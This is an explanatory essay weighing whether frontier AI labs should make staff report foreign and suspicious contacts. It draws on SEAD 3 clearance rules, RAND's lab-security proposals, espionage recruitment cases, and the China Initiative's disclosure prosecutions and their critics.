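# Should frontier AI labs require employees to report foreign and suspicious contacts?

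## What contact reporting is and what AI labs have to protect

Under contact reporting, people who hold secrets must tell a security office about certain dealings with outsiders, mainly foreigners and anyone who seems to be after the secrets. The US government requires it of everyone with a security clearance, a government decision that a person may see classified information. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also hold secrets that foreign states want. But most of their staff have no clearance, many come from abroad, and the labs are private employers subject to ordinary employment, discrimination and privacy law. A lab worried about espionage therefore has to decide how much of the government's practice to adopt, if any.

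A foreign contact is any dealing or relationship with a foreign person or body, whether or not it is suspicious. A suspicious contact is an approach that suggests an attempt to obtain secrets or recruit a source, whatever the nationality of the person making it. For example, a researcher's dinner with a cousin visiting from Shanghai is a foreign contact, and a stranger's message offering her a generous fee for a phone call about training methods is a suspicious one. A reporting rule can cover either kind or both. The choice matters to employees because those with family overseas have foreign contacts every week, though they can list them without much judgement. Suspicious contacts are rarer, and employees have to recognise them to report them.

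### The rule for clearance holders

The main US text on contact reporting is *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It applies to government employees, contractors, subcontractors, licensees, grantees and consultants who have access to classified information. *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, a page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies the directive to cleared staff at the companies the commission licenses. Members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and the president are exempt. SEAD 3 also covers people without access to classified information if they hold a "sensitive position", meaning a job in or supporting a federal agency from which they could do serious harm to national security. Their work must still be connected to the government, so the directive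 doesn't cover a lab's commercial research.

Everyone under SEAD 3 must report three sorts of unofficial contact:

- any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity;
- a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact";
- any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information.

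Whether a contact must be reported depends on the nature of the relationship, so a friendship that exists only online counts like any other. Employees don't have to report limited or casual contact in public. A report on a continuing association includes the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, the kind of relationship, how long it has lasted and how often the two are in touch. The employee has to update the report only if the relationship changes significantly.

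A "foreign national" here is anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. This includes permanent residents, even those who have lived in the country for decades. An AI lab that copied this definition would count many of its own employees as foreign nationals.

Read literally, the phrase about personal information could cover two people swapping phone numbers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared companies for the Pentagon, narrowed it for contractors. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021) makes an exchange reportable only if the employee knows the foreigner's name and nationality, the employee has given out information that the public could not be expected to have, and the contact recurs or probably will. Under ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*, people at a conference need not ask each other's citizenship unless the contact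 becomes close and continuing, and a single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners is not normally reportable. In both cases, if the foreigner seems to be trying to get sensitive information, the contact is suspicious and must be reported even if it was brief.

SEAD 3 does not exempt contact that is purely part of the job, but lets each agency set its own requirements for it. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020), a memorandum for the department's own personnel, excuses contact that occurs solely in the course of official duties and involves no bonds of affection or obligation. DCSA gives contractors the same exemption, but if the company's security officer thinks an official contact is a security concern, the officer must file an incident report. This exemption would excuse many contacts at an AI lab, where foreign colleagues,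 customers and co-authors are part of a normal day. The boundary would be awkward, though, because two colleagues who become close friends have gone beyond official duties.

The list of reportable matters grows with the level of clearance. People with Secret or Confidential access must also report applying for foreign citizenship, possessing or using a foreign passport, arrests, serious debts, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. They must report any attempt to elicit, coerce or entice classified information from them, including approaches from the media. The directive requires people with Top Secret access to report all of this, as well as foreign bank accounts, foreign property, direct involvement in a foreign business, voting in a foreign election, adopting a child who is not a US citizen, marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, and any unusual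 windfall of $10,000 or more.

SEAD 3 also requires more than contact reporting. Everyone it covers must submit an itinerary for unofficial foreign travel and, with some exceptions, wait for approval before leaving. They must also report one another for unexplained affluence, heavy drinking, criminal conduct, or unwillingness to follow security rules. A lab could adopt the contact provisions without these other requirements, so a proposal for "SEAD 3 for AI labs" should not be confused with one for contact reporting alone.

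### From the employee to the government

At a cleared company, an employee takes a report to the facility security officer, the person in charge of protecting the company's classified work. What happens next depends on the contents. Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that governs cleared companies, the company must tell its supervising agency about efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to gain unauthorised access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. It must also pass on any contact which suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. Possible espionage goes in writing to the nearest FBI field office, with a copy to the agency. Reports that reflect badly on an employee must not rest on rumour or innuendo, and a model company procedure, FISWG's *Standard Practice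 and Procedures*, has the security officer verify such information before sending it on. (FISWG is an industrial security working group in Florida.)

These reports are useful to the government even when they don't uncover a spy. According to FISWG's *Suspicious Contacts*, they help the Defense Department understand who is collecting information and how, and officials use them to teach industry which technologies are targets. Staff with a security clearance must report, but the guide only recommends it for staff without one, a group that would include most AI lab employees.

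Someone has to read the reports. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DCSA carries out less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to make at contractor facilities. Its IT system also lacks analytic tools that would make risks and regional trends easier to spot. A lab that set up its own scheme would face the same problem on a smaller scale, and it would not have an intelligence agency's files to check names against.

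### Why clearance holders have reason to comply

The most direct sanction for failing to report is loss of the clearance. Under ODNI's directive, a failure to report can lead to administrative action up to and including revocation, and a person whose job depends on access to classified information cannot do it without a clearance. Losing the clearance also rules out cleared jobs at other employers. The Department of Defense can also act against the eligibility of an employee who failed to report facts about a co-worker. Companies impose their own discipline as well, and federal regulations (eCFR) require them to have a graduated scale of penalties for security violations.

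Federal law backs this up by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government about a material fact in a matter within its jurisdiction. Applicants for a clearance fill in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which asks about foreign relatives and other foreign contacts, and they have to fill it in again later. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that all contractor staff under continuous vetting must now submit an updated questionnaire every five years. So an employee who doesn't report a foreign relationship will eventually have to either disclose it on the form or lie to the government. A false answer on a private company's internal form does not, by itself, carry that risk of prosecution.

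Clearance holders also consent to the process, since nobody has to hold a clearance. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company reports employees who no longer want to be processed for a clearance or who refuse to sign the non-disclosure agreement for classified information, and those employees go without access. Those who go ahead accept intrusive questions in exchange for access. They also get some protection. ODNI tells employees that they have due process rights and can appeal if the government denies or revokes their eligibility.

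The system is meant not to punish people for having foreign friends. Supervisors in the Department of Defense forward reports of foreign contacts as "non-incident reports", which the department does not treat as inherently derogatory. That seems important for honest reporting, since employees have a reason not to report a contact if they expect it to damage their careers.

A lab can easily copy the wording of SEAD 3, but it lacks most of the government's power to enforce it. It can withdraw access to its own systems, and in most of the United States it can dismiss people under at-will employment, the default that lets either side end a job for any reason the law does not forbid. But its staff have no government clearance to lose, and a researcher it dismisses may have a rival's offer within days.

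### What a lab has to protect

The best-known asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and without the lab's monitoring or limits on use. Weights are large files on controlled systems, so a thief needs technical access, either by hacking or through an insider who misuses their authorised access, willingly or under pressure. The weights of unreleased models are especially valuable because outsiders cannot yet use those models. Even facts about an unreleased model, such as its capabilities and release date, can help a competitor.

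Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models, are harder to protect because people can carry them in memory. A researcher can reveal one over dinner, perhaps without noticing, and network monitoring will not detect it. In principle, contact reporting can help most with leaks like this, because they happen in conversation.

Labs have tried to limit how many people can reach any one secret. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI requires a fingerprint scan to enter some rooms, isolates its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and blocks outside connections that nobody has approved. OpenAI's first compartments were so tight that some staff found them nearly impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policies told the newspaper, and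 the company later refined them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed a later *Financial Times* account that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. A lab with compartments like these already has a list of who has the most sensitive access, which it would need for any reporting rule limited to those people.

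None of this makes the labs hard to break into yet. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic that used a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below level three, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) put them "at or just below" it. The SL5 Standard, a proposed set of controls for AI labs, aims for level five. A state that can break into a lab's network has less need to recruit an employee, so a contact-reporting rule adds less protection while network security is weak. As labs improve that security, recruiting an employee becomes the easier way in.

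### What labs say they do now

Press reports of tighter personnel security go back a few years, and nearly all trace back to the *Financial Times* and its unnamed sources. In June 2024, PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed the newspaper's report that Google, OpenAI and others had stepped up screening of employees and applicants. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had enhanced its staff vetting again.

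By November 2026 the companies were commenting briefly on the record. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, as Constantin reported. Some of the people it hired to monitor insider risk came from US intelligence agencies. OpenAI said it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". It has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

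In the filing before its stock market listing that month, Anthropic wrote that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Contact reporting is meant for this second risk, because vetting during hiring can catch a false identity but does little about an honest employee whom somebody approaches two years later.

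Neither the companies' statements nor these press accounts mention a rule that requires staff to report foreign or suspicious contacts. A lab could still have one, since "insider-risk monitoring" is a broad phrase and companies have good reasons not to publicize their security rules. The security company SentinelOne has suggested that frontier labs consider controls, including travel monitoring and reporting, like those around the government's special access programs, its most tightly held secret projects. But it called this an ideal that may be out of reach.

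### Four positions

Some people favour a contact-reporting duty, which would require every employee to report defined contacts or face a penalty, because a foreign service can start with any employee and work towards those with more sensitive access. Others oppose any such duty because it would burden foreign-born staff and discourage ordinary scientific exchange, while a real spy would stay silent. A third group favours a tiered duty, which applies only to staff with the most sensitive access or is stricter for them, much as SEAD 3 is stricter at Top Secret. A fourth prefers voluntary reporting, in which labs encourage staff to report but don't penalise silence, because people tell a security team more when they don't fear it.

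## The case for requiring reports

The case for making every employee report contacts starts from how intelligence services recruit people. It runs as follows:

1. An intelligence service that wants an employee's help usually has to make contact with that employee first.
2. The employee often can't tell that the contact is part of a campaign.
3. A security team that receives reports from many employees sometimes can.
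4. When reporting is optional, employees report fewer contacts than they would under a rule.
5. A duty to report therefore gives the lab warnings that a request would not.

Evidence about recruitment and reporting could disprove any of steps 1 to 4. Whether the warnings arrive also depends on trust, because often only the employee knows about a dinner or a private message, and she can leave it unreported with little risk that anyone will notice.

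Supporters also argue that a duty to report would remove the stigma of reporting and lead coerced employees to come forward early. Both claims hold only if staff trust the people who receive the reports. A further argument is that the duty would give a lab grounds to remove the access of anyone who conceals a contact, and this does not depend on that trust.

### Proposals since 2024

Much of the current thinking about staff as a security risk at AI labs goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five-level security scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists, and identified about 38 ways to steal weights. The experts gave an ordinary operation by a leading state service a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery, and the same chance through extortion. For a state's top-priority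 operations, they put both figures above 80%. These figures are rough averages of opinion rather than rates calculated from actual cases.

At RAND's security level three, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a lab trains its staff to notice when someone is approaching them and gives them clear guidelines for reporting suspicious activity. It runs background checks on everyone and screens people with access to the weights every six months. At level four, which is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state services, an insider-threat programme like the government's covers anyone who can reach the internal network or code. A stricter programme, like the one that checks the reliability of people who work with US nuclear weapons, covers people with direct access to the weights. RAND's list of personnel measures does not include a duty to report foreign contacts as such.

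Nevo, the report's first author, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. The essay also called for clear protocols for lab employees to contact government agencies when they notice suspicious activity or receive threats.

Nevo doubts that labs will spend enough on security on their own, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone invests heavily. The same reasoning applies to contact reporting, since a lab that imposed an unpopular rule alone could lose researchers to labs without one. Supporters of a reporting duty therefore have a reason to want the government to impose it on all labs at once.

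*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale from model weights to algorithmic secrets. Level four includes "relationship-reporting requirements", under which only staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. These requirements are the closest RAND's work comes to SEAD 3.

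*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field of AI security, based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked government-supported background checks for sensitive lab staff tenth for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. According to the agenda, ordinary commercial checks can't identify problematic contacts with foreign intelligence or susceptibility to coercion. It proposes vetting that covers "foreign contacts and preferences", as well as finances, criminal history, drug use and social media. Labs would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

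The agenda also asks labs to build a culture in which employees "report concerning contacts proactively", and warns that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and put off talented people. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs, although the conflicts of interest they describe concern testing, auditing and standards more than staff vetting.

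All four publications treat the recruitment of lab staff as a serious threat, but none proposes that every employee report foreign contacts. Supporters of a universal reporting duty accept much of the publications' account of the threat but argue that it justifies a broader rule.

### From contact to warning

Most of the human methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe require someone to talk to the employee. In extortion, for example, a recruiter can persuade an employee to do a small, slightly improper favour, then tell her it was a serious offence and threaten to expose her unless she continues. If she reported the first odd request, the recruiter would not yet have any hold over her. Intelligence services have also sought long romantic relationships with people who have secrets, and meetups and conferences in the small frontier AI research community offer many chances to start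 one.

A duty to report contacts helps most when the employee is loyal at the time of the approach. It helps less with routes that don't begin with contact on the job. An intelligence service can train its own agent and help that person get hired, and such an agent will not report their handler. A disgruntled employee may already want to help a foreign state. Former employees can also pass on what they remember, after an employer's reporting rule would normally have stopped applying to them.

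*Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026) describes a case from the wind-power industry that shows both the appeal of the argument and a difficulty with it. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps US companies and universities defend against economic espionage. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese state-backed turbine maker, recruited an employee of American Superconductor to hand over the source code of its turbine control software. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value, and its workforce fell from over 900 to under 300.

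Sinovel was also American Superconductor's largest customer, providing more than 70% of its revenue. An employee's contact with Sinovel would have looked like ordinary business, and an exemption like the Defense Department's for official duties could have excused much of it from reporting. Lyons describes his cases as representative, but a few chosen examples can't show how often recruitment begins this way.

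The claim that employees often fail to recognise an approach is plausible, because in elicitation a collector steers an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person volunteers information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed, because their field values open discussion and they may not know which technical details count as secret. The experts at RAND's workshop consistently named human intelligence, a category that includes elicitation, as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic secrets.

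Lyons says much the same about recruitment, which tends to take the form of a conference invitation, a visiting post or a proposal to collaborate. Chinese talent programmes recruit experts working abroad, and he told the committee that researchers who join them often don't know that the sponsoring organisation works under contract for the Chinese government.

If that is right, a rule limited to suspicious contacts will miss some of the most skilful approaches. This is probably the best reason for requiring employees to report foreign contacts as well, such as a foreign institute's offer of a paid visit. The drawback is that employees would file far more reports, nearly all about harmless contacts.

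By combining reports from many employees, a security team might notice a pattern that no single employee could see. Suppose five researchers on different teams each receive an invitation from the same little-known institute. Each researcher might see only a flattering offer, but if all five reported it, the security team would see that someone was systematically approaching staff. A real campaign would be harder to spot if many innocent invitations arrived in the same month.

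Pooling reports would help more if it extended across labs. Gekker and colleagues observe that state attackers coordinate their campaigns while defenders often work in isolation, so a failure or attack that one organisation discovers can stay unknown to the others until it happens again. Their experts ranked improved sharing of information and incidents second in importance. Because labs lack intelligence files, Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies share what they know about threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key industry staff, who could then see classified warnings.

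The evidence is weakest on whether people under-report when they have a choice. There is good reason to expect that they do, because a report takes time, may make the employee look naive, and may cause trouble for a friend, while the benefit goes mainly to the employer. RAND supported training staff to report by citing a Defense Department study of cases between 1985 and 2017. In almost 40% of the cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking information, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

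That figure shows that colleagues can notice warning signs, but not how many of them told anyone. It also concerns what people saw in a co-worker, which may not indicate how willing they are to disclose their own contacts. Many of those colleagues probably already worked under government reporting rules. If they stayed silent anyway, that is evidence against the effectiveness of requiring reports as well as requesting them.

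A lab could get better evidence by testing its own staff. RAND recommends that security teams stage attacks on their own staff to check whether employees report them. A lab that staged approaches before and after introducing a duty to report would find out whether the duty changed how often employees report, at least for contacts that look suspicious.

Supporters want the duty to cover all staff partly because critical knowledge is spread across researchers, executives and many other employees, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Even an assistant who knows no training methods can introduce a recruiter to someone who does. Employees also change roles. A junior engineer might meet a friendly foreign consultant two years before she joins the team that trains the next model, and a rule limited to people with sensitive access would have given her no reason to report it. The lab could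 ask about existing relationships when it promotes her, which would reveal a lasting friendship but might miss a brief approach she had forgotten.

### Stigma and coercion

When reporting is voluntary, filing a report suggests that something about the contact looked bad, and an employee may not want to imply that about a friend or herself. When everyone must report, she can file because the rule requires it, as her colleagues do. RAND applies similar reasoning to lost laptops and phones, which it wants staff to be able to report easily and without blame.

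Whether this works for personal contacts depends on how the lab treats reports once they are filed. Under the same rule, someone with a large family overseas would file many more reports than a colleague without one. If the security team treats each report as routine, as the Defense Department intends to do with its non-incident reports, the stigma could fade. But if people who file many reports start to miss out on sensitive projects, staff will notice, and the requirement will have made the problem worse.

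Lyons told the committee that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under a 2017 law if they refuse to cooperate with government requests, and that the authorities also use family pressure and exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. He wants to give researchers in this position an "off-ramp" that would let them report the coercion, cooperate with the US authorities and receive protection instead of prosecution. He also proposes financial rewards or immigration benefits for participants in talent programmes and employees of front companies who come forward.

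A duty to report might strengthen such an offer. It gives a frightened employee a reason to speak that doesn't require her to accuse anyone, and a reason not to delay, because staying silent breaks the rule. She is likely to have given away less if she reports early.

But a lab can't grant immunity or a visa, and it can't protect her parents in China. The protection Lyons has in mind would have to come from the government. A duty to report could even discourage her from coming forward if she has already kept quiet for six months, since reporting now would mean admitting a breach. A lab that wanted early warnings from coerced staff would need to promise leniency for late reports, and staff would have to believe the promise.

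### Concealment as a ground for action

Lyons argues that a US technology company has no way to find out that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the People's Liberation Army, because no law requires anyone to disclose it. Even if the company discovers the tie, he adds, it lacks a "hook" for dismissing the employee, since taking the money is not a crime unless somebody can prove the theft of a particular trade secret.

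Lyons proposes making it a crime to knowingly accept money or another material benefit from a designated "Foreign Economic Espionage Organization". The government would designate named talent programmes, front businesses and similar bodies on the recommendation of the Director of National Intelligence. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the organisation was designated and that the defendant knowingly accepted the benefit. Lyons models the proposal on the law against giving material support to designated terrorist organisations, but stresses that his version targets payments, not association, membership or speech. He also wants Congress to give companies federal authority to check their employees for foreign influence, overriding a California background-check law that he says obstructs such checks.

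A contact-reporting duty would give a lab grounds to act against employees who hide foreign ties, without creating a new criminal offense. The lab would ask every employee about foreign employment, payments and specified kinds of relationships. If it later found that someone had hidden a second salary, it could remove that person's access for breaking the rule, without having to show that anything was stolen.

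Lyons probably overstates how helpless companies are. Under at-will employment, a US lab can generally fire someone for taking a secret second salary, whether or not it is a crime. His example of the gap is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who Lyons says received $50,000 a month from a university affiliated with the Chinese military. But a jury convicted Lieber in 2021 of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese ties and of tax and reporting offences, so concealing such ties could already be prosecuted when the government had asked about them.

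A reporting duty gives a private lab a clearer basis for acting. If the lab has asked everyone the same question, it can point to a false answer, where otherwise it might have only a suspicion about someone's background. This benefit doesn't depend on staff trusting the security team, but the lab still has to discover the hidden tie by some other means. Acting on false answers also conflicts with the hope of removing stigma. An employee who forgot to mention a cousin abroad has broken the same rule as one who hid a foreign salary, and if the lab uses omissions to remove people, honest staff will become more nervous about what they disclose.

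Lyons insists that any response should target the Chinese party-state, not Chinese people. He calls Chinese nationals "often the first victims" of the system and counts America's ability to attract Chinese talent among its most decisive advantages. His designation scheme fits this distinction because it singles out particular organisations and the payments they make. A duty to report every foreign contact fits it less well because it would cover parents, old classmates and friends who have nothing to do with any government. Supporters who cite Lyons on the threat can more fairly claim his backing for a duty to report payments, outside posts and pressure from a foreign state.

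## The case against requiring reports

Opponents of any reporting duty object in particular to punishing employees for omissions. They argue that labs already forbid stealing secrets, and that compulsory reporting adds a penalty for filing an incomplete report. The people most likely to file one, they say, are honest employees with many friends and relatives abroad, while someone who works for a foreign intelligence service will leave out the contact the lab most needs to know about.

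Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies for foreign states, and one in ten of the honest employees fails to report a contact because they forget it or misjudge whether the rule covers it. Even if all five spies lie and the lab discovers every omission, about 99% of the people it catches breaking the rule are not spies. These numbers are invented, but spies are so rare that more honest employees than spies would break the rule under almost any realistic assumptions.

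Asian American organisations, civil-liberties groups and researchers developed this argument in response to the government's treatment of university scientists, so applying it to AI labs takes some extrapolation. Opponents mostly draw their evidence from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. They also object on labour-rights grounds that a private employer can dismiss someone over a form without a hearing.

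### The China Initiative

The department's stated goal was to prosecute "trade secret theft, hacking, and economic espionage", and to protect critical infrastructure from risky foreign investment and compromised supply chains. Chu and Hirono (2025) quote this goal in a letter they wrote with other Democrats in Congress against reviving the programme. Officials thought universities were especially vulnerable because of their openness. According to ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine, they believed China was using professors, postdocs and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors" of intellectual property.

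The department never released data on the programme or explained how it chose which cases to include, so the best count comes from journalists. An analysis by MIT Technology Review, which The Daily Northwestern (2025) cites, found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases by December 2021. The magazine counted 23 cases (30%) that concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had allegedly failed to disclose a Chinese post or Chinese funding. It counted only 19 that included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Research integrity cases became more common as the programme went on, and made up 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. About 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent.

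Critics sometimes overstate these findings. WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* quotes the president of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that "the bulk of the indictments" were over failures to disclose Chinese affiliations, which is roughly true of the cases against academics but not of the whole programme. The popular figure that about 75% of the cases produced no conviction includes cases that were still pending. But the academic cases are the closest parallel to a lab's reporting rule, and few of them uncovered theft. ASEE Prism found that theft was involved in only two of the cases in which academics pleaded guilty or were convicted.

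Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, became the best-known defendant. In January 2021 prosecutors charged him with hiding Chinese ties when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. They contended that he and his research group had received at least $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a Chinese university, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ drops China Initiative case against MIT professor*. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. An Energy Department official had told them that the agency didn't believe Chen was required to disclose the Chinese posts at the time, and the official didn't think it would have refused the grant if it had known, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Rollins (2022), the US attorney in Boston, announced that her office could no longer prove its case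 at trial. Chen later wrote in *Science* that the Energy Department "should have spoken up when it counted", the American Institute of Physics reported.

FBI agents watched Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, for nearly two years on suspicion of spying and found no evidence of it. In 2020 prosecutors charged him instead with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law can't fund collaboration with China. The jury at his trial deadlocked in June 2021. In September the judge acquitted him on every count because the government hadn't shown that he meant to defraud NASA. By then the University of Tennessee had fired him, and he didn't return to his job until 2022.

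Hu's case closely fits the opponents' argument, because investigators found no spying but prosecutors still charged him over a form. Chen's case raises a slightly different problem, because prosecutors and the agency that received his application disagreed about what he had to disclose. He spent a year under indictment before the disagreement was resolved.

### Why the department ended it

The Justice Department dropped the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said that prosecutors had acted only out of "genuine national security concerns", but that grouping cases under the China label had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He argued that the resulting loss of trust could itself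 harm security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets. He also cited scientists' complaints that the grant cases had created a "chilling atmosphere" for research. Later surveys found considerable fear among scientists of Chinese descent.

Employees' trust is important for AI labs. If the security services in China have just visited an employee's parents there, the lab badly needs to hear from her, but she may also be the employee most afraid of what the lab will do with her report.

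Olsen allowed disclosure cases to continue, but his division would supervise them and consider whether the scientist had intended to deceive, whether the omission was material, and whether it had any connection to national or economic security. Voluntarily correcting earlier omissions and resolving the related administrative inquiries would count against prosecution. A lab could write the same tests into its own rule. This would remove much of the danger to honest staff, but it would also make the rule harder to enforce, since the lab would have to establish whether an employee who left something out meant to deceive.

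### What defenders say

The initiative's supporters thought the department had given in to criticism at the expense of security. Grassley (2022), a Republican senator, wrote to Olsen that China was "undoubtedly the top source of all espionage investigations". He repeated the department's own figure that 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, places 74% of its 152 incidents in the second of the two decades it covers, though the think tank cautions that this may partly reflect more public reporting.

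Defenders can also point to convictions. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of stealing trade secrets on coatings for drinks cans. These cases show that the threat was real, but they concerned theft, and prosecutors didn't need a disclosure rule to bring them. (Theft prosecutions have critics too, including Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*.)

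Some of the non-disclosure cases are better evidence for a reporting duty. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his Chinese ties while he worked on about $4 million in federal health grants, and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. His case and the conviction of Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, show that disclosure rules sometimes catch deliberate concealment. Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, has defended disclosure cases to The Daily Northwestern. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, describes "technology transfer disguised as collaboration" as part of China's espionage campaign. If that is right, a hidden affiliation can matter even when nobody can prove that the researcher passed on a particular secret.

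Opponents can reasonably answer that these cases justify asking about foreign jobs and money. A paid post has a contract and a salary, so an employee is unlikely to forget it. Nothing in the Lieber or Zheng cases suggests that a list of their friends would have been useful to their employers.

### Attempts to bring it back

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a spending package. The accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies and called ending the initiative "deeply irresponsible". Advancing Justice – AAJC, a civil rights group, and its allies gathered 82 organisations behind a letter of protest. The letter complained that the initiative had diverted resources from real espionage to pursue people with a "nexus to China", according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*.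 *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that lawmakers dropped the language before the package's final passage in January 2026.

A separate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), has gone further. It would set up a "CCP Initiative" inside the Justice Department for six years. A House committee approved it 14 to 9 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2025* (2025), and it reached the House calendar in June. The bill tells the department to prioritise theft, hacking and insider threats, and doesn't mention disclosure forms. But it also asks for a strategy against "nontraditional collectors", including researchers in labs and universities, and that could lead to the same kind of case again.

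Some lawyers think the China Initiative has already resumed, though not under that name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *China Initiative 2.0*, reported that Fisher had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reported that Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to less visible civil enforcement. Defence lawyers see the people who hire them, so their impressions are a poor measure of how many investigations there are. Still, this news will affect how a lab's foreign-born staff react to a new requirement to report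 their contacts.

### Dismissal instead of prosecution

The most obvious weakness in the comparison with the China Initiative is that a lab can't charge anyone with a crime, so an employee who breaks a reporting rule doesn't face prison or a year under indictment. A lab could also avoid the confusion in Chen's case by stating clearly what it wants to know. Its rule would apply to everyone, whereas the Justice Department looked for cases connected to China.

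A lab has to prove less than a prosecutor does. Chen and Hu went free because prosecutors had to show that an omission was material or that the defendant meant to deceive. Under at-will employment, a lab can dismiss someone over an omission that was neither material nor meant to deceive, provided it doesn't break another law, such as the ban on discrimination by national origin. Clearance holders can appeal when the government revokes their eligibility, but most lab employees would have only whatever review the company chose to offer. Hu's case is also a warning, because his university fired him long before a court decided whether he had done anything wrong.

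For some employees, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. People on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, normally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A well-known AI researcher who resigned might easily find a sponsor in that time, but it would be harder if she had been dismissed for concealing a foreign contact, because a rival lab with similar worries about espionage would probably hesitate to hire her. A US citizen dismissed for the same omission would not face this deadline.

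The penalty for not reporting would fall most heavily on immigrants, who also tend to have the most contacts to report. This is a serious objection to automatic penalties, but a weaker one to a rule that lets people correct mistakes, reserves dismissal for deliberate concealment, and has someone outside the security team review the decision. Opponents may doubt that a lab would keep to these limits after a real theft, when managers would be under pressure to act quickly.

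### A file worth stealing

The second main argument against a duty to report is that the reports would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A lab that collects them will build up a file on its employees' friends, partners and relatives. A recruiter could use it to identify researchers who have parents in a country where the state can put pressure on them, or who are in a relationship that might be useful. Reports of suspicious contacts would also reveal which of the service's own approaches the lab had noticed.

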